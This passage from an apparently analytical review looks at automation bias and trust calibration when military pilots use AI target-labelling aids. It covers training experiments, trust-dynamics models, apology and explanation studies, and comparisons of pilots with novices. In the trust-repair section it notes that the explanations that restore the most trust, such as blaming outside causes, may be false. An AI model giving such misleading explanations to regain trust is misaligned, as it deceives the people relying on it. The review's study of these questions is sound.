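Students who received the briefing followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either other group. The order to check had no significant effect by itself, and neither did the "Verify" prompt or the second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

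It is somewhat unclear which errors the briefing reduced. A published abstract that appears to cover the same experiment and a parallel one with professional pilots says the briefing reduced omission errors in students. Skitka's report gives the group averages for commission errors and states that omission errors did not change, so it is probably correct.

The briefing may have worked because it gave students a reason to check, or because it told them what their own mistakes would look like. They still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the map or gauges. Bahner and colleagues' students had also heard a warning, but 80% of those who had not practiced with failures overlooked the first fault the aid missed. Both results suggest that people can know an aid is fallible and that they should check it, and still not check it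 when it matters.

Skitka compared the groups only on the errors they made when the aid was wrong. The briefed students may have judged each instruction better, or they may have become less willing to follow any instructions, even correct ones. Bahner and colleagues likewise did not report how often their students rejected correct diagnoses. An instructor therefore cannot tell from either study how much under-reliance came with the improvement.

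### Whether training can prevent automation bias

These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Dietrich Manzey co-wrote that review and worked on the Berlin experiments. Two years before the review, he and his colleagues had called experiencing automation failures during training an effective countermeasure.

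The two positions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Two of the 11 students who had practised with missed faults still overlooked the first one in the test, and most students in both groups followed the wrong diagnosis. No training in these experiments reliably eliminated these errors. The review's conclusion is therefore a good reason not to treat training as a complete safeguard. It is a weaker reason not to train at all, because an air force would gain a great deal from a method that only reduced errors.

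The conclusion also applies better to instructions than to experience with failures. In Skitka's experiment, orders and prompts to verify had almost no effect. Practice with failures had a much larger effect in Berlin, where it was compared with a warning, so those results measure what experience adds to a warning.

None of these experiments compared failure practice with Skitka's fuller briefing or combined the two. That comparison would be valuable because a briefing takes minutes and needs no simulator. The two might also complement each other, since Skitka's briefing reduced only commission errors and practice with missed faults reduced only omission errors. But the tasks were so different that this pattern could be a coincidence.

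### From students to pilots

The students in Berlin took the test straight after their practice, but a pilot might fly for months between simulator sessions. The experiment with a one-week gap is closer to a pilot's situation, and its results on trust are not encouraging. The different kinds of training had given people different levels of trust in the automation, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

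The protection may last even after the difference in trust disappears. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust recovered after an early failure, but participants still checked the aid often. Experience after training will probably matter too. Everyone in the one-week experiment encountered new failures during the test, which could have made their opinions more alike. Pilots would more often see a long run of correct labels, which might weaken their habit of checking.

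A related problem is how often the aid failed. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, it mishandled two of ten faults during practice and three of 14 during the test, about a fifth each time, so the students had learned to expect roughly the right number of failures. Pilots, however, would practise with an AI that the instructor had made to fail often and then fly with one that rarely does. They might gradually stop checking, or they might keep checking as if a fifth of the labels were wrong, which would take attention they need for flying.

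The life-support system was also unusually easy to check. A few readings could confirm or disprove most diagnoses, and the students had already learned to find faults by hand. Failure practice may do much less for pilots whose sensor readings are ambiguous, or who have never learned to classify an emitter without the AI. It would still make them suspicious of the AI's labels, but they could not tell which ones to doubt.

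Experiments of this kind with modern AI are scarce. Hurault and colleagues' practice session for aircrew is close to what an air force would do, but their comparison group had no practice. A better experiment would give two groups the same practice and feedback, but make the AI fail for only one of them. It would test both groups weeks later, with an AI that was nearly always right, on both practised and unpractised errors.

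The Berlin experimenters chose their aid's errors in advance and could make the same kinds of error appear in training and in the test. An air force using modern AI would have to predict how it will fail in combat, and a software update could change those failures. If protection is as specific as these experiments suggest, practising with the old version's errors might do little to prepare pilots for the new ones.

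## How trust falls and recovers after an AI error

A trainee who catches an injected error will usually trust the AI less afterwards. This loss of trust helps if the trainee had trusted the AI too much, but does harm if the trainee starts rejecting correct labels. An instructor therefore needs to know how far trust is likely to fall and what restores it.

### Why one error outweighs several successes

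*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the classic experiment by Lee and Moray (1992). Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after trials 26 and 40, when a pump failed to respond accurately.

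Part of this asymmetry is rational. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI is good, with labels that are right 99% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is poor, with labels that are right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one correct label raises the chance that the AI is good from 90% to 92%, because both kinds of AI are usually right. One wrong label instead cuts it from 90% to 31%, because a poor AI makes 20 times as many mistakes. After that, it takes 15 correct labels in a row to bring the pilot's estimate back to 90%.

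But people also respond to things unrelated to how good the AI is. Yang and colleagues asked 75 adults to pick which of two pictures they had seen earlier. Each person chose a picture, saw an aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether the final answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. They did this 40 times, with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

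| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust roughly three times as much as a right one raised it. Trust fell more when the person ended up with the wrong answer (5.0 points) than when they ignored the aid and got it right (3.7 points). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the aid was equally wrong both times. But the people whose trust fell 5.0 points had also given up a right answer to follow the aid, so they may have been reacting to being misled as well as to the result.

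Two trainees who face the same injected error may come away with different opinions of the AI. The one who attacked the decoy will probably trust the AI less than the one who caught the mistake, although both saw the same evidence about its reliability. The instructor would need to point this out to both of them.

### How far trust falls and how fast it returns

A simple rule shows what happens when people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Let *T* be a pilot's trust, from 0 to 1:

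- After a failure, trust falls by 0.4*T*.
- After a success, trust rises by 0.1(1 − *T*).

If a pilot's trust starts at 0.8, one AI failure lowers it to 0.48. The AI's first success afterwards raises trust to 0.53, and each later success adds a little less. It takes ten successes for trust to pass 0.8 again.

If errors come at random, average trust under this rule settles at the level where gains and losses balance. The table compares that level with how much Yang and colleagues' participants trusted their aid after the last of the 40 trials, with their trust ratings rescaled to 0–1.

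| How often the aid is right | Average trust under the rule | Participants' trust |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.82 |

People were much more forgiving of AI errors than the rule implies, at least in a picture-matching task where mistakes had little consequence for them. A pilot whose life depends on the AI might be less forgiving.

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to their own participants' ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reprint it, and with rounded numbers it is:

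trust now = 0.57 × previous trust − 0.74 × fault now + 0.30 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

Trust runs from 1 to 10, performance from 0 to 100, and fault size from 1 to 4. If the largest fault lasts one trial and doesn't reduce the plant's performance, trust is about 3.0 points lower on that trial, 0.5 points lower on the next and 0.3 points lower on the one after. If the fault continues, the loss grows to about 4.1 points. A real fault would usually reduce performance too, which would lower trust further.

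This recovery is much faster than the simple rule of ten successes would suggest, probably because each trial was a whole run of the plant rather than a single decision. One run gave people plenty of time to see that the pumps were working again, while a pilot who sees five labels in a mission gets much less evidence.

Raeth and Reising adapted the trust equation for combat pilots by adding danger as a factor and a longer memory of past faults. They assumed rather than measured that inexperienced pilots react mostly to the latest events, while experienced pilots take a more balanced view of the system's history.

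*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. People's use of the automatic controls depended on both their trust in the controls and their confidence in running the plant by hand. Pilots who have lost trust in the AI's labels might therefore keep following them if they trust their own judgement even less. Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, as instructors hope pilots will.

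Trust usually becomes steadier with experience. Guo and Yang (2020) modelled this in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, using data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones that reported threats. Their model keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and predicts trust as α / (α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. For most participants, the amount added for a failure was larger than the amount added for a success.

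Suppose trust is α/(α + β), where each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 2.5 to β. A person with α = 8 and β = 2 has trust of 0.8, and one failure cuts it to 0.64. Another person with ten times as much experience, so that α = 80 and β = 20, also has trust of 0.8, but one failure cuts it only to 0.78.

In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, a first failure after 20 correct diagnoses cut trust sharply, and a second failure cut it less. The model instead implies that an error after long experience should hardly matter. Trust may become steady because people have seen the system fail and then work again, not just because they have seen it succeed many times. This would be another reason to inject errors in training, since a pilot's trust should then fall less after the first real error. The evidence is weak, though, because the students who had already seen a failure also had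 less trust to lose.

Guo and Yang's model did not fit everyone. Some participants' trust swung unpredictably, and four of the 39 almost always reported very low trust. One injected error might suit most trainees but be far too much for a few, so an instructor would have to ask each trainee how much they now trust the AI.

### Apologies and explanations

Researchers have mostly studied trust repair as something a machine does for itself. In *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, Pak and Rovira (2023) use a definition that de Visser, Pak and Shaw proposed in 2018, in which trust repair is an autonomous system's attempt to raise a person's trust after doing something that lowered it. In a typical experiment, a robot makes a mistake and then apologises, explains, denies responsibility or promises to do better.

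Messages meant to repair trust have very little effect on average. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert that compared repair with no repair across 22 studies and 3,763 participants. The effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best.

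The results for apologies alone are mixed. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three earlier studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. The content of the apologies may explain some of the disagreement. Kox and Kerstholt tested apologies from an intelligent agent with an expression of regret, an explanation, both or neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the agent expressed regret, and recovered more when the agent also gave an explanation.

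The effect of an apology also depends on who receives it. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, found that an apology helped civilians regain trust but did not help military participants. Apologies from a cockpit AI may also fail to restore fighter pilots' trust. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that people who generally tend to trust were more receptive to apologies. If these people are also the most likely to over-rely on an AI, apologies would work best on the pilots who least need their trust restored.

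The effect of an apology may also wear off. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust in a robot through a success, a scripted failure, an apology and a short period of reflection. Participants aged 18 to 24 quickly lost the trust that the apology had restored, but those aged 25 to 30 kept it.

Pak and Rovira treat trust repair as persuasion, which could explain why only some repairs last. People with the time, ability and motivation may think through an informative message and change their minds because of its content. People who are busy, or who receive a message with little information, may respond to something simpler, such as a polite tone. The theory predicts that trust regained by thinking through an explanation will last, while trust regained through a bare apology will soon fade.

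The timing of a repair may matter too. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with a simulated emergency, in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building when it tried to repair their trust after its mistake than when it tried during the mistake. In the paper's own study, the robot explained itself while the failure was still happening, to improve the chances of restoring trust.

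*When Robots Say No* describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which explanations repaired trust best when they blamed something outside the robot. This is a problem for training because the explanation that restores the most trust may be false.

In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants met a hazard, and their human or robot partner then explained what had gone wrong. When the partner said it had failed to detect the threat, people regained trust in its ability, goodwill and integrity. When the partner said it had put the mission first and knowingly taken a risky route, they regained trust only in its ability. A pilot might react the same way to an uncrewed aircraft that exposed them to a missile because its software put speed ahead of their safety.

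*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred chatbot apologies that included an explanation, but they disagreed about the right apology for a hallucination, where a chatbot makes something up. Their preferences don't show which apology would help them use the chatbot better.

### Denials, promises and good performance

A denial puts the blame elsewhere. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot that had gone to the wrong room could claim that someone had given it the wrong room information. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research showing that a denial can be worse than no attempt to repair trust. *Would You Trust Me Now?* also found that denials made people more uncomfortable than apologies or offers of compensation. But a denial is sometimes accurate. If a faulty sensor gave bad data to the software that labels emitters, the pilot needs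 to know that, even though it sounds like an excuse.

Promising improvement after an error is risky because the machine may not improve. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites evidence that trust falls more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler attempts to repair trust. An instructor takes the same risk by telling pilots that the next software update will fix a problem.

In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, compensation worked better than an apology, an explanation, a denial or silence. This finding is hard to apply in the cockpit because an AI assistant has few ways to compensate a pilot for a wasted missile.

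Apologies, denials, explanations and promises become less convincing if the errors continue. Wadley (2023), in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, reports on a study in which none of the four fully restored trust after three mistakes. Pak and Rovira predict that repetition should make informative explanations more effective, but *WSM-Aware HRI* describes research in which explanations lost their effect, as did apologies and promises. The two may be compatible, because hearing a sound explanation twice may help people remember it, while a second failure suggests that the first explanation was wrong or that nobody fixed the problem.

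Trust lost to a fault can also recover as the machine runs without errors. Lee (2020) confirmed this in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* by repeating some of the early pasteurisation experiments. Good performance rebuilds trust more slowly than an apology does, but it gives people real evidence about how reliable the system is.

An AI's correct labels after an error can still mislead pilots. If the AI fails only when an enemy jams its sensors, a hundred correct labels in peacetime are almost no evidence of how it will perform when jammed. A pilot's trust could recover completely even though the pilot has no more reason to trust the AI under jamming.

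### When repair is the wrong goal

Most of these experiments count a repair as successful if trust goes up. That makes sense when people have lost too much trust in a good system. An instructor who uses failure injection may be trying to lower trust. Kox (2025) argues in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* that the goal is calibrated trust, not maximum trust.

Suppose a pilot's trust in an AI is 0.95, but only 0.80 is warranted. Under the rule above, one failure cuts the pilot's trust to 0.57. Of the 0.38 lost, 0.15 corrects the pilot's excess trust and the other 0.23 is an overreaction. An apology that brought trust back to 0.95 would undo the correction along with the overreaction. Without any repair, the pilot would trust the AI too little.

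As the AI performs well, the pilot's trust doesn't automatically stop rising at the right level either. Under the same rule, eight successes in a row bring trust back to 0.80, but 21 bring it above 0.95 again. An AI that is right 80% of the time would rarely succeed 21 times in a row by chance, but it easily could if it flew only in conditions that suited it.

None of the experiments described here tested whether an apology after a training error makes people check less later. It might not, since Reichenbach and colleagues' students kept checking as their trust recovered. But those students regained trust through correct diagnoses, which they had checked themselves. An apology gives trainees no practice in checking, and it may give them a reason to stop if it persuades them that the problem is over.

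De Visser and colleagues, whose work Pak and Rovira summarise, list "trust dampening" alongside trust repair as a way for a machine to manage a long relationship with a person. Dampening means lowering expectations that have become too high. An instructor who injects AI failures into a simulation is also dampening trust, and a message that immediately restores trust works against this. An air force whose AI apologises for its errors might want to turn that feature off in the simulator, or at least find out how it affects trainees' checking of the AI.

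### What an instructor can add in the debrief

An instructor can teach a pilot which of the AI's labels to doubt by linking an error to a condition the pilot will recognise. For example, they might explain that the AI mistook a decoy for a radar because only one of the four aircraft had a clear view of it. The pilot can then be suspicious of labels that depend on one aircraft and keep using the rest. Raising or lowering the pilot's overall trust would not teach them this distinction.

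Suppose the AI gives 100 labels, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and its errors are concentrated in this way:

| Aircraft with a clear view | Labels | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Only one | 20 | 12 | 8 |

A pilot who has time to check only 20 labels will check an average of two wrong ones if they pick at random, but eight if they pick the 20 that depend on a single aircraft. Pilots using either method might give the AI the same overall trust rating, but those using the second have learned which labels are more likely to be wrong.

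A machine could display a similar explanation, but an instructor's main advantage is having chosen the error and so knowing what caused it in the simulation. AI software that can't tell a decoy from a radar may also be unable to work out why it went wrong. The instructor can also replay the event, ask what the trainee noticed at the time and correct a mistaken theory. Without that help, a trainee might blame the wrong sensor, or might decide after one uncrewed aircraft makes an error that none of them can be trusted.

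Pak and Rovira's theory also supports explaining errors after the flight. Pilots who are avoiding missiles have little attention for an explanation of sensor angles, so they may respond to its tone or ignore it. In a debrief, they have time to think about it. However, the theory also implies that delay makes trust repair less effective, and a debrief might come an hour or more after the error. An instructor could avoid the delay by pausing the simulator, but this would interrupt the mission and might make trainees expect a pause after every mistake.

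Most of the evidence for this kind of debrief is indirect. Pak and Rovira based their predictions largely on research on persuasion, not on tests of trainees. The experiments with robots suggest that explanations can help restore trust, but they did not test whether people became better at telling good outputs from bad ones. Bahner and colleagues combined failures with feedback in their training, so they could not measure what the feedback added.

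A fairly simple experiment could settle the question. All trainees would see the same injected errors. One group would learn only that the AI had been wrong, while the other would also learn which condition had caused the error. Some weeks later, the researchers would compare how often each group checked labels in that condition and in others. If the explanation works, the second group should check more in the risky condition but not in others.

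With this method, a pilot who learns that the AI fails when only one aircraft has a clear view may wrongly assume that it is safe whenever several do. In the example, that pilot would still follow two wrong labels out of 80, which might be acceptable. But if an enemy built a decoy that fooled all four aircraft at once, the pilot would trust the wrong labels because of the debrief. The instructor has to explain that the AI may also fail in conditions nobody has found yet.

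## How fighter pilots and novices differ in their response to AI errors

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students with a few hours of practice. Fighter pilots might catch a wrong label sooner than students because they have spent years judging instruments under pressure, or later because they are so used to reliable equipment. Most of the evidence on pilots comes from interviews and surveys about an automatic safety system on the F-16, and from two simulator experiments with uncrewed aircraft.

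### A safety system that pilots cannot check

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) steers an F-16 away from the ground when a crash is imminent. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into terrain because they lose their sense of which way is up or black out in a hard turn. When about 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground, Auto-GCAS rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the Air Force added the system to its fleet in September 2014, after decades of development.

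Pilots have no time to check Auto-GCAS as they might check a label on a tablet. They decide in advance whether to leave it on and whether to keep flying as carefully as they did without it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains how they can get both decisions wrong. Pilots may switch the system off if they distrust it, or fly more aggressively if they trust it too much, perhaps judging how low they can go by the two arrows that show when it is about to act. Flying that way would be dangerous, because the designers aimed to prevent only up to 98% of the kinds of crash on record.

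Lyons works at the Air Force Research Laboratory, which has studied pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS for years. For this study, the researchers interviewed 15 test pilots. The pilots cared most that the system didn't take over when they didn't need it. To prevent unneeded takeovers, engineers had asked pilots to fly towards terrain, pull up at the last moment they found comfortable and rate their anxiety. They then set the system to act no earlier than a pilot would. The test pilots also trusted Auto-GCAS because they had seen it work and because it pulled up the way they would have.

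Auto-GCAS can fail by pulling up when there is no danger, or by not pulling up when there is. Pilots notice the first kind every time, but would discover the second only moments before a crash, if at all. The test pilots' trust therefore depended heavily on the kind of error they could see. The trust of pilots who direct CCAs could likewise depend heavily on wrong labels if they hear more about those than about missed radars.

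Trust in Auto-GCAS also depended on things other than its performance. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, describes what seem to be the same 15 interviews, with test pilots aged 28 to 65. Some had trusted the system before they flew with it because they respected the engineers. Many said that younger pilots, the "Nintendo" generation, accept new automation more easily than older ones, and some expected older pilots to be the slowest to trust Auto-GCAS. These were opinions about other pilots from people who had helped to develop the system, so they justify comparing age groups but don't establish that the groups differ.

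The pilots in the laboratory's survey were more typical. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* tests a standard theory that people adopt technology they find useful and easy to use. It draws on answers from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, collected shortly after the system entered service. Only about 12% of them, or roughly 17 pilots, had experienced an activation. The system had never taken control of the other pilots' aircraft, so their trust in it must have come largely from its reputation, their training and their general attitude to automation. Pilots will probably form their first opinions of an AI assistant in the same way, before they have seen it make a mistake.

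*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots during the system's early years in service. The pilots described a healthy scepticism and blamed early faults on hardware. This lets a pilot keep trusting the software after a fault, which is good judgement if a broken part caused the fault, but means dismissing a warning if the software did.

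The Auto-GCAS studies are only a partial guide to how pilots will treat an AI that labels targets. They collected pilots' opinions of a system that rarely acts, and didn't observe how pilots responded when it was wrong.

### One unreliable aircraft among four

A pilot with four CCAs has to decide how much to trust each one. In earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with students, people who saw one unreliable component also trusted the reliable ones less. Researchers call this the pull-down effect.

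Suppose four aircraft each send a pilot 25 labels. Three of the aircraft each get 24 right and the fourth gets 15 right, so 87% of all the labels are correct. A pilot who sees the four as a single system and trusts each of them at 87% will be too suspicious of the three good aircraft, which are right 96% of the time, and far too trusting of the fourth, which is right 60% of the time.

In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested whether fighter pilots show the pull-down effect. Dolan (2024) describes the experiment in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen experienced pilots, some active and some retired, flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each one, they watched four CCAs for errors, reported any odd behaviour, and chose one to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included one unreliable aircraft,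 and in the other two all the aircraft worked perfectly.

The pilots did not trust the reliable aircraft significantly less when an unreliable one was flying with them. They reported a higher workload for the unreliable aircraft than for the reliable ones. Pilots who trusted an aircraft more also tended to report a lower workload. Trust may make the job easier, or an aircraft that behaves well may be easier both to manage and to trust.

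The researchers also gave some of the aircraft different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, hoping to help pilots distinguish between them. This made no significant difference, possibly because the pilots were already doing so.

This result suggests that trainers can make one aircraft fail in a simulation without making experienced pilots distrust the others. But 13 people are too few to rule out the pull-down effect. A simple comparison of the same 13 people under two conditions would detect a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) only about 40% of the time. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat the experiment with other groups.

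The experiment also does not show that the pilots' experience made the difference, because no students flew the same scenarios. The task itself may explain why the pull-down effect did not appear. The researchers had asked the pilots to watch each aircraft for errors, which would encourage anyone to judge the aircraft one at a time. On a real mission, pilots would have to do this unprompted while flying their own aircraft.

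Judging each aircraft separately is also right only when the aircraft fail independently. In this experiment, the fault was confined to one CCA. If that aircraft had a damaged sensor, the pilot would have no reason to trust the other three less. But CCAs of the same type are likely to run the same software, and if that software can't recognise a new kind of decoy, all four aircraft will probably make the same mistake. A pilot who sees one aircraft make it should then trust the others less too. Students who trusted the other components less after one failed may have been making a reasonable guess, since the components looked alike.

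Pilots need to work out which aircraft failed and why. The F-16 pilots who blamed hardware for Auto-GCAS's early faults had at least formed a theory about the cause. An instructor who injects only isolated faults would teach pilots to assume that when one aircraft fails, the others are fine.

### Pilots and non-pilots in the same missions

Scielzo and Lin's experiment is the closest to a direct comparison of pilots and novices. Both work for CAE, a flight simulator manufacturer, which paid for the study. Half of their 28 participants had flown military aircraft, for an average of about 1,600 hours. Most of the aircraft types were fighters, but they also included trainers and an attack helicopter. The other half had little or no flying experience.

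Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, with five emitters to classify per mission. Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in the two missions the researchers grouped as having good recommendations, and 2.37 in the two with bad ones. Participants also followed the recommendations less often in the bad missions and classified fewer emitters correctly, even though they could have opened the readings from each aircraft to catch the wrong scores.

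It is hard to say exactly how good the recommendations were, because the paper gives two different accounts of missions 3 and 4.

| Mission | Correct scores according to the paper's design table | Correct scores according to its results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last 2 of 5 | Last 2 of 5 |
| 2 | All 5 | All 5 |
| 3 | None | First 3 of 5 |
| 4 | First 2 of 5 | None |

The researchers counted missions 2 and 3 as good, and missions 1 and 4 as bad. According to the results section, 80% of the scores were correct in the good missions and 20% in the bad ones. In the design table, the figures are 50% and 40%, which could hardly explain such a large difference in trust. Participants also trusted the system significantly more in mission 3 than in mission 4, which would be odd if every score in mission 3 had been wrong, as the table indicates. The results section is therefore probably right, but anyone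 building on the study should check with the researchers first.

Scielzo and Lin found that trust was higher in mission 3, which began with three correct scores, than in mission 1, which began with three wrong ones. They suggest that the early scores anchored people's trust, which then changed little when the accuracy changed.

This conclusion doesn't follow, even if the results section describes the missions correctly. Mission 3 had more correct scores overall (three rather than two), which would raise trust whatever their order. There is also a problem with averaging trust over a whole mission. Imagine a participant who has no bias at all and whose trust always equals the share of scores that have been right so far:

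| Share of scores right after each emitter | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1 (three wrong, then two right) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 40% | 13% |
| Mission 3 (three right, then two wrong) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 60% | 87% |

This fair participant would seem to trust the system far more in mission 3 because the good scores came early and counted towards the average for longer. To test the effect of first impressions, researchers would have to give two missions the same number of correct scores in opposite orders and compare people's trust at the end. An instructor deciding when to inject an error can't conclude from this study that early errors do more lasting damage than late ones.

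Because participants rated their trust throughout each mission, the trust scale captured changes that a questionnaire afterwards would miss. Scielzo and Lin also calculated a version that gave more weight to ratings entered soon after participants were told whether they had classified an emitter correctly. These weighted ratings correlated fairly well (0.59) with a standard questionnaire that participants filled in after each mission, but had no significant relationship with how often participants followed the recommendations or how accurately they classified the emitters.

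The groups differed mainly in their general attitude, with the pilots, if anything, readier to trust a machine. Before flying, the pilots scored 3.96 out of 5 on a questionnaire about their tendency to trust technology, and the non-pilots scored 3.58. In their comments at the end, the two groups expressed distrust about equally often, but the pilots made more positive comments about the CCAs.

However, the pilots were also much older, with an average age of 50 compared with 33 for the non-pilots. In the missions without hostile boats, older participants reported more trust in the system. With only 14 people in each group and such a large age gap, it is unclear whether flying experience or age explains the difference. The age finding seems to conflict with the test pilots' view that older pilots are slower to trust automation. But pilots who volunteer for a study of uncrewed aircraft may be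 unusually keen on them, and a 50-year-old with a military flying background may have little in common with a 25-year-old on a first squadron tour.

Scielzo and Lin did not report whether pilots followed fewer wrong scores than non-pilots. The study shows that the two groups, taken together, lost trust in a bad system, but it does not show that experienced pilots were better at spotting which of its scores were wrong.

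### Experts follow wrong advice too

Evidence from other settings, such as the experiment in which pilots followed a faulty icing aid, suggests that expertise offers only limited protection against automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use accidents in aviation and air defence to warn that this bias can cause knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

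In two of the best-known military cases, crews made opposite mistakes, relying too much on an automated system in one and too little in the other. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these partly to errors in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established habit of leaving it on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

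Both crews were trained professionals, so the cases show that military training does not reliably prevent either over-reliance or under-reliance. They can't show how often experts make such errors, because investigators study only the engagements that end in disaster. The Patriot case also involved more than individual judgement. A pilot whose squadron routinely accepts the AI's labels may do the same, even after good training.

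Experts can also learn to guard against complacency. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) reports that experienced airline pilots have developed their own strategies for doing so. Airline pilots work with much the same automation for years, which gives them time to learn how it behaves. Fighter pilots could have less time to do this if their software is updated frequently.

### Knowing about AI is not the same as knowing how to fly

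A pilot can be an expert in air combat and know very little about AI. Horowitz and Kahn studied knowledge of AI in an online experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers scored each participant's AI background by combining what they knew about AI, how much they had heard about it and how much they had used it.

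People with a moderate AI background were the most likely to follow the AI's advice. Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background changed their answer 20% of the time after advice from the AI. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

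If the same is true of pilots, a short introduction to AI could make some of them rely on it more, by moving them from the bottom of the curve to the middle. But the experiment compared different people and did not teach anyone about AI, so it can't show what a course would do. The top of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions about how AI works.

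Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was as likely to be right as wrong. A more useful measure is the share of changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share was about half for those with the least AI background and nearly 70% for those with the most. The people with the most background seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, which calibrated reliance requires.

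Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
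| Switched to a wrong answer from the AI, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of trials in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes closest to the over-reliance rate an instructor would want to know, although it leaves out people who had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them. By this measure, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to adopt a wrong answer from the AI.

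The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for an adviser that had "undergone extensive testing" as for one still in testing, while the civilians treated the two almost identically. The fighter pilots who distinguished between four CCAs were doing something similar. Relying on an adviser's credentials was sensible, but it didn't help in this experiment because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one.

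The cadets and civilians had similar scores for general trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but these scores didn't capture how their views differed. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

The cadets' military education may not explain why they responded differently from the civilians, because the two groups also differed in many other ways. The cadets were far better at the task. The civilians identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 50%, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The civilians also came from nine countries and did the experiment in 2022, whereas the cadets did it in 2025, after chatbots had given many people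 direct experience of AI errors.

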